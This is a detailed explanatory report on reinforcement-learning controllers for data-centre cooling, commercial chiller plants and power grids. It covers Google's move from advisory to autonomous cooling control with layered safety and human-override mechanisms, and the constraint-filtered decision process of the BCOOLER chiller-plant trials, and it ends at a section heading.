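# Reinforcement learning in power-grid, data-centre cooling and building control: what real deployments show

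## How cooling plants and power grids are controlled, and where reinforcement learning fits

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, uses the results of its past decisions to learn which actions bring the most reward over time. Such agents have run cooling equipment in data centres, commercial chiller plants and a few houses. Power-grid companies have also tried them, mostly on simulated networks, though a few tools have reached control centres. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Building Energy Management* (2019) dates the first use of RL in heating and cooling control to 1996. In 2006, researchers tested a controller based partly on RL in a laboratory building in Ankeny, Iowa. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025)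 found no further RL test in a commercial building after that until 2016.

All of these plants and grids had working controls before anyone tried RL on them, and most of those controls stayed in place afterwards.

### From a warm room to the outside air

Heat leaves a large building in stages. In a data centre, fans push cool air from under the floor into a "cold aisle", the servers warm it, and it returns from a "hot aisle" to the cooling equipment, a layout that the US Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* describes. In an office the air comes back from the rooms instead. Either way the warm air then passes over a coil full of chilled water. (Some computing halls skip most of the air. In NLR's *Data Center Cooling System*, a US national laboratory describes a hall where liquid must carry away at least 90% of the heat.)

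*WaterSense at Work* (2023), a US Environmental Protection Agency handbook, gives typical temperatures for chilled-water systems. Water leaves the chiller, a large refrigeration machine, at 38 to 45°F (3 to 7°C) and returns 10 to 20°F warmer. Inside the chiller, a refrigerant absorbs the water's heat and turns to gas. A compressor drives the gas into a condenser, where it becomes liquid again and gives up its heat to a separate water loop. This condenser water arrives at 80 to 85°F (27 to 29°C) and also warms by 10 to 20°F. It then flows to an outdoor cooling tower, where evaporation carries the heat into the air.

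The compressor does less work when the temperature gap between the two loops is smaller, so warmer chilled water and cooler condenser water both save compressor energy. But warmer chilled water absorbs less heat per litre, so pumps and fans may have to move more water and air. Cooler condenser water takes more work from the tower fans, and the weather limits how cool it can get. The combination that uses the least energy therefore changes with the load and the hour, sometimes abruptly. For example, ENERGY STAR's *Consider Water-Side Economizers* notes that in cold, dry weather the condenser water can do the cooling itself and the chiller can stay off.

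### Setpoints, local controllers and the rules above them

Operators usually control each machine by giving it a setpoint, a target value such as a chilled-water temperature, rather than moving valves by hand. A local controller then adjusts the valve, fan or compressor until the sensor reading matches the setpoint. Most local controllers are variants of the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) loop, which corrects according to the present error, the accumulated error and, in some versions, how fast the error is changing. These controllers hold their setpoints well. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of under 0.5°F (0.3°C) for the variation in room temperature under a well-set PID loop. HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.

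Supervisory control chooses the setpoints and decides which machines run. In a large building, this happens in the building management system, the computer network that gathers sensor readings and sends commands to the equipment. It normally runs a rule-based controller, a fixed program of engineers' rules that chiller engineers call the sequence of operations. A rule might start a second chiller once the first has run near capacity for ten minutes. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain that such rules waste energy because there are a huge number of possible setpoint combinations, the best one depends on weather and load, and the plant changes as equipment ages. Their team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, tested RL on two chiller plants.

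An RL agent could work at several levels of this control stack. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish agents that retune a PID loop, agents that replace it, hybrids with a planning controller, and agents that only choose setpoints and schedules. Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 206 field tests of RL and a rival planning method, and found that about 70% of commercial tests and 75% of residential ones adjusted setpoints and left the device-level loops alone. This choice matters for safety as well as convenience. In the plants that Luo and colleagues worked on, the building management system checked every command from the agent and could alter it before it reached a machine. The system could also switch back to the old rule-based controller, which served as the fallback controller, meaning the one that takes over when the learned controller is off.

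### What a grid operator has to keep in range

A transmission operator, the company that runs a high-voltage network, cannot send power from a chosen generator to a chosen town. Current divides among the available lines according to their electrical properties, and the operator can only change the conditions that affect this flow. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a primer for machine-learning researchers, sets out the requirements that a grid must meet at all times.

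Generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. Grid frequency, nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, falls when generation runs short and rises when there is too much. According to Kelly and colleagues, a deviation of about 2 hertz is likely to bring down an entire grid. Voltages have to stay within roughly 10% of their nominal values, and each line has to stay within its current limit. The heat in a wire grows with the square of the current ($P = I^2R$), and hot metal expands, so an overloaded line sags towards the ground until current can jump across the gap. When a line disconnects, its share of the power moves to the remaining lines and may overload them in turn, so one fault can become a cascade.

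Under the N-1 rule, a power grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and now carry 60 each. Both are within their limits, but if one fails, the other has to carry 120. Under European Union rules for transmission operators, the grid is in an "alert state" if no available countermeasure would fix such a problem. The rules also require each operator to simulate a list of possible losses at least every 15 minutes. Whether a person or software chooses the actions, checking compliance with N-1 requires a model of the grid, because sensors measure only its present state.

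When the simulation shows a problem, the most common remedy is redispatch, in which the operator pays power plants to change their output so that less power crosses the strained line. The alternative is a topology action, a change in how lines and loads connect at a substation. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) distinguishes line switching, which takes a line out or puts it back, from bus splitting, which divides one substation into two electrically separate nodes. Both cost a negligible amount of money, as the paper says, but they carry some risk, and European rules require operators to weigh the chance that a topology change itself causes a failure or short circuit.

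Operators use topology less than they could because the number of possible configurations grows so quickly. Twenty lines that can each be in or out give about a million configurations, even before counting the ways to split substations, and the exact optimisation problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. RL could help with this problem, which is narrower than running the whole grid. In the 2020 competition for which Kelly and colleagues wrote their primer, the simulator handled voltage and the balance between supply and demand, while the agents dealt with overloaded lines.

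### Reinforcement learning in a chiller plant

The chiller plants studied by Luo and colleagues illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. Every five minutes the agent receives a state, which is 50 numbers such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. It responds with an action, a list of 12 values that includes setpoints and on/off choices. Five minutes later it receives a reward, which is the negative of the plant's energy use over that interval, so lower energy use means a higher reward. A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns states into actions. The state contains only what the sensors report, so it leaves out, for example, the crowd about to walk into the shopping centre. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their 50 numbers may not include everything that determines what happens next.

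An agent that chased each reward separately would do badly, because actions have delayed effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant running one chiller uses 50 kilowatt-hours in every five-minute step. Starting a second chiller pushes the next step up to 60, but each of the following eleven then needs only 45. Over the hour that comes to 555 against 600, so the action with the worse immediate reward is the better one. The value function captures this. It gives the total reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows policy $\pi$:

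$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is how far ahead the sum runs, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The related action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ gives this total when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. With a good estimate of $Q$, the agent can compare the actions available in its current state and choose the one with the highest value. Many RL algorithms alternate between improving that estimate and improving the policy that relies on it.

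Left at that, the agent's best plan would be to switch the plant off. Luo and colleagues therefore pose a constrained problem, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le a_t \le y, \qquad c(s_t, \dots, s_{t+h}) \le u$$

The first condition is an action constraint, which limits the command itself, for example by keeping a chilled-water setpoint between 40 and 48°F. A few lines of code can enforce it before the computer sends the command. The second is an observation constraint, which limits the sensor readings over the next $h$ steps, for example by keeping the water that reaches the building at or below 50°F. Nobody can check these readings in advance, so the agent has to predict them, and it may break the limit if its predictions are wrong.

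### Planning with a model instead

Model predictive control (MPC) is the main alternative to reinforcement learning (RL). The controller uses a model of the building and a forecast of weather and occupancy to plan ahead, typically by two to 24 hours. It carries out only the first step of the plan, takes new measurements and plans again. MPC therefore optimises each time it makes a decision, whereas an RL agent has usually done much of its optimising during training and stored the result in a policy or value function.

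RL and MPC overlap. Model-based RL, as van der Sar and colleagues define it, uses a known or learned model to simulate outcomes and plan ahead, which is also a fair description of MPC. Some MPC controllers also use a neural network as their model. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues repeat earlier researchers' complaint that the two communities write the same problem in incompatible notation, which seems to explain some of the apparent difference between the methods.

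How an engineer states the limits can matter more than which method enforces them. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of one heating problem, a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump. In the soft version, the controller receives a penalty for each degree outside the comfort band, multiplied by a weight. In the hard version, it must stay within the band or, where that is physically impossible, receive a very large penalty for leaving it. At the largest weight in the main comparison, MPC and two RL algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use. Going from soft to hard changed energy use by 7 to 33%. These percentages will not transfer to other buildings, because they come from one simulated house with perfect forecasts. But any study that gives RL a soft limit and MPC a hard one is comparing the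 limits as well as the algorithms. Even a hard limit does not guarantee comfort, since the RL version enforces the band only on average and the MPC version only as far as its model and forecasts are right.

### Where the experience comes from

An agent can learn online, by trying actions on the live plant and observing the results. But an untrained agent could damage a chiller or take months to learn anything useful, so researchers look for other sources of experience. Every RL field paper in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues trained its agent in a simulator first. Because a simulator requires a model of the building, this weakens the common claim that RL spares engineers the work of modelling each one.

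Offline RL avoids the simulator by learning from recorded data, such as months of sensor logs from the rule-based controller. However, the logs cover only what the old controller did, and may contain little about untried settings that might produce savings. In practice, deployments mix these categories. Luo and colleagues began with recorded data, then retrained the agent every day, adding data from the days when it was in control.

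### What "deployed" can mean

This report distinguishes four situations. Simulation involves no physical equipment. A decision-support tool reads real data and recommends actions, and a person chooses and carries them out. A field trial is a time-limited test on real equipment. In permanent closed-loop control, the plant normally runs on the controller's commands, which take effect without a person entering them, and there is no end date. The order does not rank the four by usefulness, since operators may consult a decision-support tool daily for years, while a closed-loop trial can last only two days.

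Authors can truthfully call any of the last three "deployed", since the software is installed at a working site and connected to live data. But the word doesn't indicate who enters the commands or for how long. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), for example, is a comparison test in home heating and cooling. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe software that first monitors a building passively, later suggests adjustments and finally sends setpoints itself. They note that owners whose policies restrict automation may carry out the recommendations by hand. They also use "static and dynamic deployment" for an agent tested on a simulated office, which extends the term to all four situations.

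Khabbazi and colleagues found 2,892 papers on MPC and RL in building heating and cooling, but only 4% were field studies, which test controllers on real equipment. Of the 206 tests in those field studies, 23 used RL. Among the commercial MPC and RL tests with a known duration, 46% lasted less than a week and 27% lasted a month or more.

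## How Google moved from AI recommendations to direct control of data-centre cooling

In July 2016 Google announced that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool one of its data centres by up to 40%. People still made every change by hand then. In August 2018 Google announced that a successor system was sending commands directly to the cooling equipment. Both systems predicted how the plant would respond to different settings. Much of what Google published about the second system describes ways to block a bad command or take back control.

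### Predictions and emailed advice

The project grew out of the spare-time work of Jim Gao, a mechanical engineer who helped design and run Google's data centres. In Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, a podcast interview, Gao recalls writing to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, after its program AlphaGo had beaten a champion at the board game Go. He argued that running a data centre was a similar game, with a score to improve, controls to move and limits to respect. (Gao now heads Phaidra, a company that sells this kind of control, so he has an interest in how the story sounds.)

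The score was power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe using past readings from thousands of sensors to train an ensemble, a group of neural networks that predict the same quantity separately, to predict the average future PUE. Two more ensembles predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could reject recommendations that would push either outside its limits.

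Evans, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing data center controls using neural networks*, a patent that DeepMind filed in January 2017, explain how such predictions can become a recommendation. The software lists combinations of settings, such as a cooling-tower setpoint of 68 degrees with a pump speed of 500 revolutions per minute and ten cooling units running. It divides continuous controls into steps, so a valve that can be anywhere from closed to open might have 21 positions. It then discards every combination that would break a limit, according to the temperature and pressure networks, and scores the rest. In the cautious version, the score for a combination $a$ is

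$$\text{score}(a) = \mu(a) + \lambda\,\sigma(a)$$

where $\mu$ is the average PUE that the networks predict, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their predictions and $\lambda$ is a fixed number. The lowest score wins. Suppose, with invented numbers and $\lambda = 1$, that one combination has an average prediction of 1.100 and a standard deviation of 0.020, while another has 1.110 and 0.005. The first looks more efficient, but its score is 1.120 against 1.115, so the software recommends the second. Subtracting the $\lambda\sigma$ term instead would favour combinations that the networks disagree about, which is a way to collect information about unfamiliar settings.

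Operators then reviewed the advice and entered the changes themselves, so the 2016 system was a decision-support tool. Gao remembers that he and the operators at a site in Iowa thought some of the first recommendations must be wrong. They tried those recommendations anyway, and energy use fell.

### What the 40% and the 15% referred to

The 40% was a reduction in the energy used for cooling. Evans and Gao also report a 15% reduction in "PUE overhead", the part of PUE above 1, which includes cooling, electrical losses and other energy that never reaches the computing equipment. If both percentages describe the same test, cooling made up about 37.5% of the overhead, because 40% of 37.5% is 15%.

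The saving in total energy was much smaller. Evans and Gao report that the test produced the lowest PUE in the site's history, which Computer Weekly put at 1.06. If PUE also averaged 1.06 while operators followed the advice, the 15% cut reduced overhead from about 0.071 to 0.06 units per unit of computing energy. Total energy then fell from 1.071 to 1.060 units, or by about 1%. A less efficient site could save more. In *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), a news article, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey puts cooling at around 10% of a data centre's energy use. At that share, a 40% cut in cooling energy would save about 4% of the total.

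News reports have often confused these quantities. eWeek's *Google Taps AI to Cut Energy Used to Cool Its Data Centers* (2016) reported a 15% fall in overall energy use, and Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported a 15% improvement in overall PUE. Neither fits the other figures. If PUE had fallen by 15% to 1.06, it would have started at about 1.25, a saving of 0.19 units per unit of computing energy. For that to be 40% of the cooling energy, cooling would have had to use 0.47 units, almost twice the site's whole overhead.

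Evans and Gao support the 40% figure with a graph of what they call a typical day of testing. PUE drops sharply when the recommendations go on and jumps back when they go off, so the change is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the post does not give the length of the test or explain how the team allowed for weather and load. It also describes the saving both as "up to" 40% and as a consistent 40%. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still calls this result the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable.

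### Why the operators asked for automation

The operators had learned from the AI's recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) gives the example of spreading the cooling load across more machines. It doesn't explain why this saved energy, but one likely reason is that the power a fan or pump draws rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed can move as much air as one at full speed, for about a quarter of the power. Gao told Trellis, in *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, that the system had also suggested reducing a water flow that engineers would conventionally have increased.

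However, carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Gao says the operators were tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes and entering settings by hand. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. According to 9to5Google, they also wanted finer, more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes.

Gao says that nobody on the team knew at first whether software in a remote computing centre could operate large cooling machines. He recalls standing in a 90-megawatt data centre while a colleague submitted a code change from a laptop, and a chiller the size of a bus started up beside them. This showed that the connection worked, but the team still had the harder problem of deciding which commands to send.

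### One control cycle, every five minutes

Gamble and Gao describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. Thousands of sensors supply a snapshot of the cooling system, which goes to the AI system in the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The software removes actions in which it has low confidence and actions that break a list of safety constraints written by the data-centre operators.
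4. From the actions that remain, it picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
5. It sends this action to the data centre.
6. The local control system checks the action against its own, separate constraints.
7. If the action passes, the local control system carries it out.

This was supervisory closed-loop control by this report's definitions, because nobody had to approve or enter the commands. It was also meant to last, since Google announced no end date.

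It is less clear whether Google's cooling systems should be called RL. Neither of Google's two announcements uses the term, although the 2018 news article and Gao both do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) won't count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that the controller used RL rather than predictive control. The best such source is probably the 2022 chiller-plant paper by Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked at DeepMind and Google. They call their own algorithm RL and describe it as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Their controller predicted the results of possible actions, chose the action with the best prediction and retrained each day on data that included its own decisions, which amounts to improving a policy through experience. If Google's 2018 system also learned from its own decisions, it was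 RL in the same sense. The case for the 2016 recommender is weaker, because the announcement describes networks trained on historical logs and doesn't mention retraining on the results of the system's own decisions.

### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, most of them in a single line. *Integrating machine learning into control systems for industrial facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022) explains how several of them could work. It is a patent application that Google first filed in April 2017. Patent applications cover many possible designs, so Google may not have built everything the team considered.

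The first mechanism, uncertainty estimation, guards against unreliable predictions about conditions that were rare in the networks' training data. The software eliminates low-confidence actions, however much energy they are predicted to save. This check can miss errors if confidence is based on agreement between networks, as in the 2017 patent, because networks trained on similar records can make similar errors.

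Two-layer verification guards against commands outside the permitted limits. The cloud software applies the operators' list of constraints first, and the local control system then applies its own. The second check protects the plant if the cloud software has a fault or an outdated list, and it lets the people on site set the final limits. In the patent application's example, a site allows at most ten cooling towers to run at once. If ten are running and the cloud system sends a command to start another, the local controller rejects it. The application also describes checking how fast recent recommendations have changed and how much they vary, since settings that swing back and forth may mean the predictions have become unstable.

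Even a command that passes both layers can have a bad result, such as a water temperature that is within its permitted range but proves too warm for the servers half an hour later. Continuous monitoring therefore checks whether the plant is violating its safety constraints while the AI is in control. In the patent application's version, the local controller checks the sensor readings before adopting new settings and treats the plant as unsuitable for AI control if a temperature is already above its threshold.

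The fourth mechanism is constant communication between the cloud and the plant. The patent application describes a "heartbeat", a regular signal from the AI system. If the local controller receives no heartbeat for longer than a set time, it switches to the default controls. Without this fallback, a broken connection could leave the equipment running on old commands while the weather and the load changed.

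The other four mechanisms concern how the plant leaves AI control:

- Automatic failover moves the system to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state if it violates the safety constraints. This guards against a delay while somebody notices the problem and decides what to do. The post does not define the neutral state, but the patent application describes holding the last known good settings and then changing over to the default controls.
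- Smooth transfer guards against the switch itself causing trouble. The old rules may call for quite different temperatures and machines, and imposing all of them at once could jolt the plant.
- Rules and heuristics serve as the fallback controller, so that the plant still has a working control program when the AI is off.
- Human override takes precedence over any AI action. It covers problems that the automatic checks were never designed to recognise, and operators can leave AI control at any time.

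According to the news article, a data-centre manager could also see how confident the algorithm was in the changes it proposed. Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators intervened or the automatic failover ran, so their post describes the design of these protections but gives little evidence of how they performed.

### A growing gain inside a narrowed range

At the launch of autonomous control, the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the baseline from before AI control. Nine months later the improvement was around 30%. Gamble and Gao measured this in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton means removing about 3.5 kilowatts of heat. Unlike the 2016 figure, this measure adjusts for how much cooling the servers needed, so the 12% and 30% improvements are not directly comparable with that figure.

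Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to more data. Over the period their graph covers, September 2017 to July 2018, the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Their explanation is plausible, but the seasons also changed over those months, and a comparison with past performance can't cleanly separate the effect of learning from that of weather or other changes at the sites.

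Google achieved this gain while deliberately limiting the system to a narrow operating range. Suppose a plant would use the least energy with its chilled water at 52°F, but operators let the AI choose only between 44 and 48°F. The AI then misses the savings available above 48°F, but a wrong prediction can do less damage, and the plant stays closer to conditions that operators know and past data cover. Gamble and Gao acknowledged this trade-off between risk and savings in 2018 and said Google would widen the limits as the technology matured.

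Even within those limits, the system surprised Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data-centre operator. He called it "amazing" that the AI had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the building. Engineers already knew that producing cold water takes less energy in cold weather, but the AI found that this particular plant could save energy by departing from its usual water temperature. Fuenffinger is also named as an inventor on the patent application, so he was closer to the project than an ordinary user.

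Google's data centres were favourable places to try this. Luo and colleagues note that the cooling load there is fairly stable, whereas the load in a commercial building changes with the number of people inside. Gao says he realised after leaving Google that its data was unusually plentiful, clean and easy to use. Some of his later customers did not record the necessary data.

### Where the public record stops

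In 2018 Google said the system was running in "multiple" data centres, and Gao told Trellis that the company planned to extend it to more. Google did not name the sites or say how many there were. Its 2016 announcement described a test at a live data centre and a plan for wider use, which does not support Data Centre Magazine's claim that Google deployed the networks across its global fleet from that year.

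Google's later statements are vaguer. In *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, an episode of a Google podcast, a senior Google engineer discusses using AI to optimise cooling plants. Fortune (2025) reported Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that the company uses AI in its control systems to monitor heat exchange in data centres. These remarks suggest that Google still uses AI somewhere in its cooling operations, but not necessarily to choose setpoints. *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, a current Google page about its data centres, gives a fleet-wide average PUE of 1.09 for 2025 and does not mention AI-controlled cooling.

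Google does not appear to have published how many sites use the system today, which algorithm they run or whether the company ever widened the operating range. The most detailed public account of its autonomous cooling is still the August 2018 post, which covers less than a year of operation.

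## Choosing each action under constraints in two commercial chiller plants

DeepMind, Google and Trane later tested a similar controller, BCOOLER, on two commercial chiller plants. Much more information about this controller is public, and Luo and colleagues describe it in enough detail to follow a single decision from sensor reading to command. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus. The other cooled a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so the agent had to learn from the plants' own records.

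### What the controller read, predicted and set

The engineers chose the agent's 50 inputs from 176 measurements. At one site, the agent's 12 outputs included a water temperature for each of three chillers (40 to 52°F), a temperature for the cooling towers, a pump flow, a water pressure, and how many chillers, towers and pumps to run.

The neural network predicts the effects of commands but doesn't choose them. It takes the 50 readings and one candidate set of 12 commands, and makes 25 predictions about the next 15 minutes. One is the plant's average power. The other 24 are the highest or lowest values of sensor readings that have to stay within limits. The network predicts these extremes because an average could hide a breach. For example, readings of 44.0, 45.6 and 44.2°F average 44.6°F, but the second exceeds a 45°F limit.

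During training, the network learns to match what the meters and sensors showed in the 15 minutes after each recorded decision. Many RL algorithms instead learn partly from their own estimates of later rewards. Luo and colleagues preferred a fixed window partly because facility managers find it easier to understand than a discount factor. The drawback is that the model does not account for effects that come after 15 minutes.

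BCOOLER uses an ensemble of ten such networks with the same structure, each starting from different random weights and receiving the data in a different order. The team retrained all ten every day. A month of operation supplied only about 10,000 examples, a tiny fraction of what Google's data-centre system had.

### One five-minute decision

The agent starts each decision by listing candidate combinations of the 12 temperature, flow and pressure settings. Even with only four possible values per setting, there would be about 17 million combinations, and the agent has about a minute to finish. It therefore builds the combinations one setting at a time and drops any that break an action constraint before adding the next setting. This leaves about 100,000 combinations. If there are more, the software keeps a random sample of about that size. Most of the candidates are close to the current settings,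 so that the agent can make fine adjustments, and a few are further away.

The ten networks then make their 25 predictions for every candidate. For each observation constraint with an upper limit $u$, a candidate $a$ stays on the list only if

$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation and $\alpha$ is 1. Take a made-up case in which the water supplied to the building must not exceed 45°F. A candidate with a prediction of 44.2 ± 0.5°F passes, because the sum is 44.7. Another with 44.6 ± 0.6°F fails at 45.2, although its average prediction is below the limit.

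One standard deviation is a modest margin. If the spread between the networks' predictions matched their true error and the errors followed a bell curve, a candidate action that only just passed would still break the limit about one time in six. The true risk could be higher because the networks may share errors.

In 95% of decisions the agent exploits, meaning that it takes the action that looks best on present knowledge. It predicts the plant's power use for each candidate action, adds the prediction's standard deviation, and picks the action with the lowest total, as in the cautious version of DeepMind's 2017 patent. For example, it would pick a candidate at 310 ± 5 kilowatts over one at 300 ± 20, because 315 is lower than 320. Adding the standard deviation also helps guard against underestimates. The lowest of 100,000 imperfect predictions is likely to be too low, and a large standard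 deviation is a warning sign of that error.

In the other 5% the agent explores. It now subtracts the standard deviation, which gives 280 and 305, so uncertainty counts in favour of the first candidate. The agent doesn't automatically take the lower total, but draws at random with the probabilities

$$P(a_i) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\text{score}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,\text{score}_j}}, \qquad \text{score}_i = -\mu_E(a_i) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(a_i)$$

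where $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the mean and standard deviation of the power predictions. With scores in kilowatts and the published $\beta$ of 0.01, the agent would choose the first candidate about 56% of the time and the second about 44%. If the first then turns out to use 290 kilowatts, the next day's training data contain something that the networks did not know.

The agent makes 288 decisions in a full day of control, so about 14 of them are experiments. Each experiment has to pass the same filters as an ordinary action. This limits the harm an experiment can do, but it also prevents the agent from trying actions that its predictions wrongly rule out.

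### Writing down 83 limits

Before the tests, the engineers and facility managers had to state what the agent must not do, and they ended up with 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. The managers had never needed such a list. Luo and colleagues explain that the managers could recognise a problem when they saw it, but found it very hard to think of every such situation beforehand and express it mathematically. The old rules avoided many bad combinations because nobody had programmed them, but an agent that searches through 100,000 combinations can find ones that nobody had reason to forbid before.

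Some limits were also complicated in themselves. One took this form:

$$t_1 \le \min\left(h_3,\; 3 + \max\left(h_1,\; \min\left(l_1,\; l_1 + \tfrac{h_1 - l_1}{h_2 - l_2}(o_1 - l_2)\right)\right)\right)$$

Here $t_1$ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are either sensor readings or values that managers could change. The formula seems to set a limit that changes with conditions. For illustration, let $o_1$ be the outdoor temperature, with $l_1 = 48$, $h_1 = 42$, $l_2 = 60$, $h_2 = 80$ and $h_3 = 50$. The water may then be as warm as 50°F on a 60°F day, 48°F on a 70°F day and 45°F on an 80°F day.

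The team considered penalising the agent for each breach, but found it very hard to get anyone to set the penalties, for example by saying how many kilowatt-hours half a degree of water temperature is worth. They also could not guarantee that the agent would stay within every limit, because the observation constraints apply to future readings. BCOOLER's filter is a compromise that keeps the plant within the limits if the predictions are right, and the engineers made manual corrections where that was not enough.

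Constraints that were sensible individually sometimes ruled out every action when combined. Luo and colleagues don't publish the conflicting rules, but a hypothetical case shows how this can happen. If two chillers require two condenser-water pumps, each pump must deliver at least 1,100 gallons a minute, and another rule caps the total at 2,000, then every possible action breaks a rule once both chillers are running. The team first noticed such conflicts when the agent produced no action, then identified the rules responsible and corrected them with Trane.

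The engineers found less obvious cases of over-constraint by comparing the agent's decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times the old controller had done something that the new constraints prohibited, and the agent would have done the same if allowed. The managers' list was stricter in places than their normal practice, so the team relaxed those limits. This was reasonable because the plant had already been running that way, but it means the constraints came partly from the tests. Engineers at a new site should expect to revise theirs after the agent is running.

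### A model that ignored its own actions

The early networks predicted energy use well but were almost useless for control. When the engineers varied the proposed commands and kept the sensor readings the same, the predictions often did not change.

The cause was the training data, which was less than a year of records from the rule-based controller. That controller always responds to the same conditions in the same way, and it held many settings constant throughout. A network can't learn the effect of a setting that never changes. It also struggles to isolate the effects of settings that do change, because they change with the weather and the load. If the second chiller always starts on hot, busy afternoons, the network can predict high energy use from temperature and occupancy, and the number of chillers adds no information. Its error on the old records will be low, but it can't predict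 what would happen with only one chiller running on the same afternoon.

More recent work suggests that larger models and longer records don't solve this problem by themselves. In *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose forecasting models on simulated houses with heat pumps. With 21 days of records from a normal controller, one model, Chronos-2, forecast the room temperature accurately. They then had it forecast the temperature with the heat pump supplying water 6°C warmer than planned, and the forecast hardly changed. They measured the predicted effect with a "response gain", which is 1 when a model predicts the right size of effect and 0 when it predicts none. Longer ordinary records improved the forecasts but not the gain. Only records with strong, deliberate variation in the water temperature brought the gain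 close to 1.

*BuilDyn* (Koch, Krug and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this problem in a single simulated building. A model trained on a year of ordinary control correctly predicted whether the room would warm or cool in 76% of cases, against 96% for a model trained on data in which the heating repeatedly ramped up and down. A general model trained on many normally controlled buildings was right in 54%. The team tested all three at one moment on one winter night, so the exact percentages mean little, but the direction matches what happened at the chiller plants.

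Luo and colleagues found the problem with tests they call unit tests, after the small automatic checks that programmers run on parts of their code. Each test takes one recorded situation, changes one command and compares the change in the prediction with the change that engineers expect. For example, the team knew that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy, so they compared records with similar outdoor conditions. Two chillers used more power than one at a cooling load of around 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. A usable model had to predict the same reversal. Another test raised and lowered the chillers' setpoint by half a degree from 42°F.

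The team wrote down a few dozen relationships of this kind and generated many tests from them. It then combined the results into one number:

$$M = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\frac{\left|\text{predicted change}_{d,r} - \text{expected change}_{d,r}\right|}{n_r}\right]\right]$$

The inner average is over recorded situations $d$ and the outer average is over relationships $r$, while $n_r$ puts kilowatts, degrees and flow rates on a comparable scale. A lower $M$ is better. $M$, rather than ordinary prediction error, became the main basis for deciding whether to install a new model.

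Two changes to the training brought the predictions closer to the expected effects. The engineers first cut the inputs to the 50 measurements, starting with the commands that directly affect a prediction and adding only a few important sensor readings. This gave the network fewer ways to make predictions without using the commands. They also divided the network into parts with separate inputs. For instance, the part predicting water flow could rely on the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump. The team accepted that these changes sometimes increased ordinary prediction error.

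Even then the model did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps draw a lot of power. The team solved this by training only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, discarding the rule-based controller's records, which were about ten times as numerous. BCOOLER's experiments had varied the pumps in conditions where the old rules always made the same choice. Collecting data this way is slow, at one example every five minutes, but the managers expected the agent to match the old controller within a few weeks.

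Because the unit tests take their expected answers from engineers' knowledge and past data, a model that discovered a real but unfamiliar effect could score worse than one that reproduced accepted views. This caution is probably right for a controller that switches large machines, but it favours savings that engineers can already explain.

### A hand-written rule for the number of chillers

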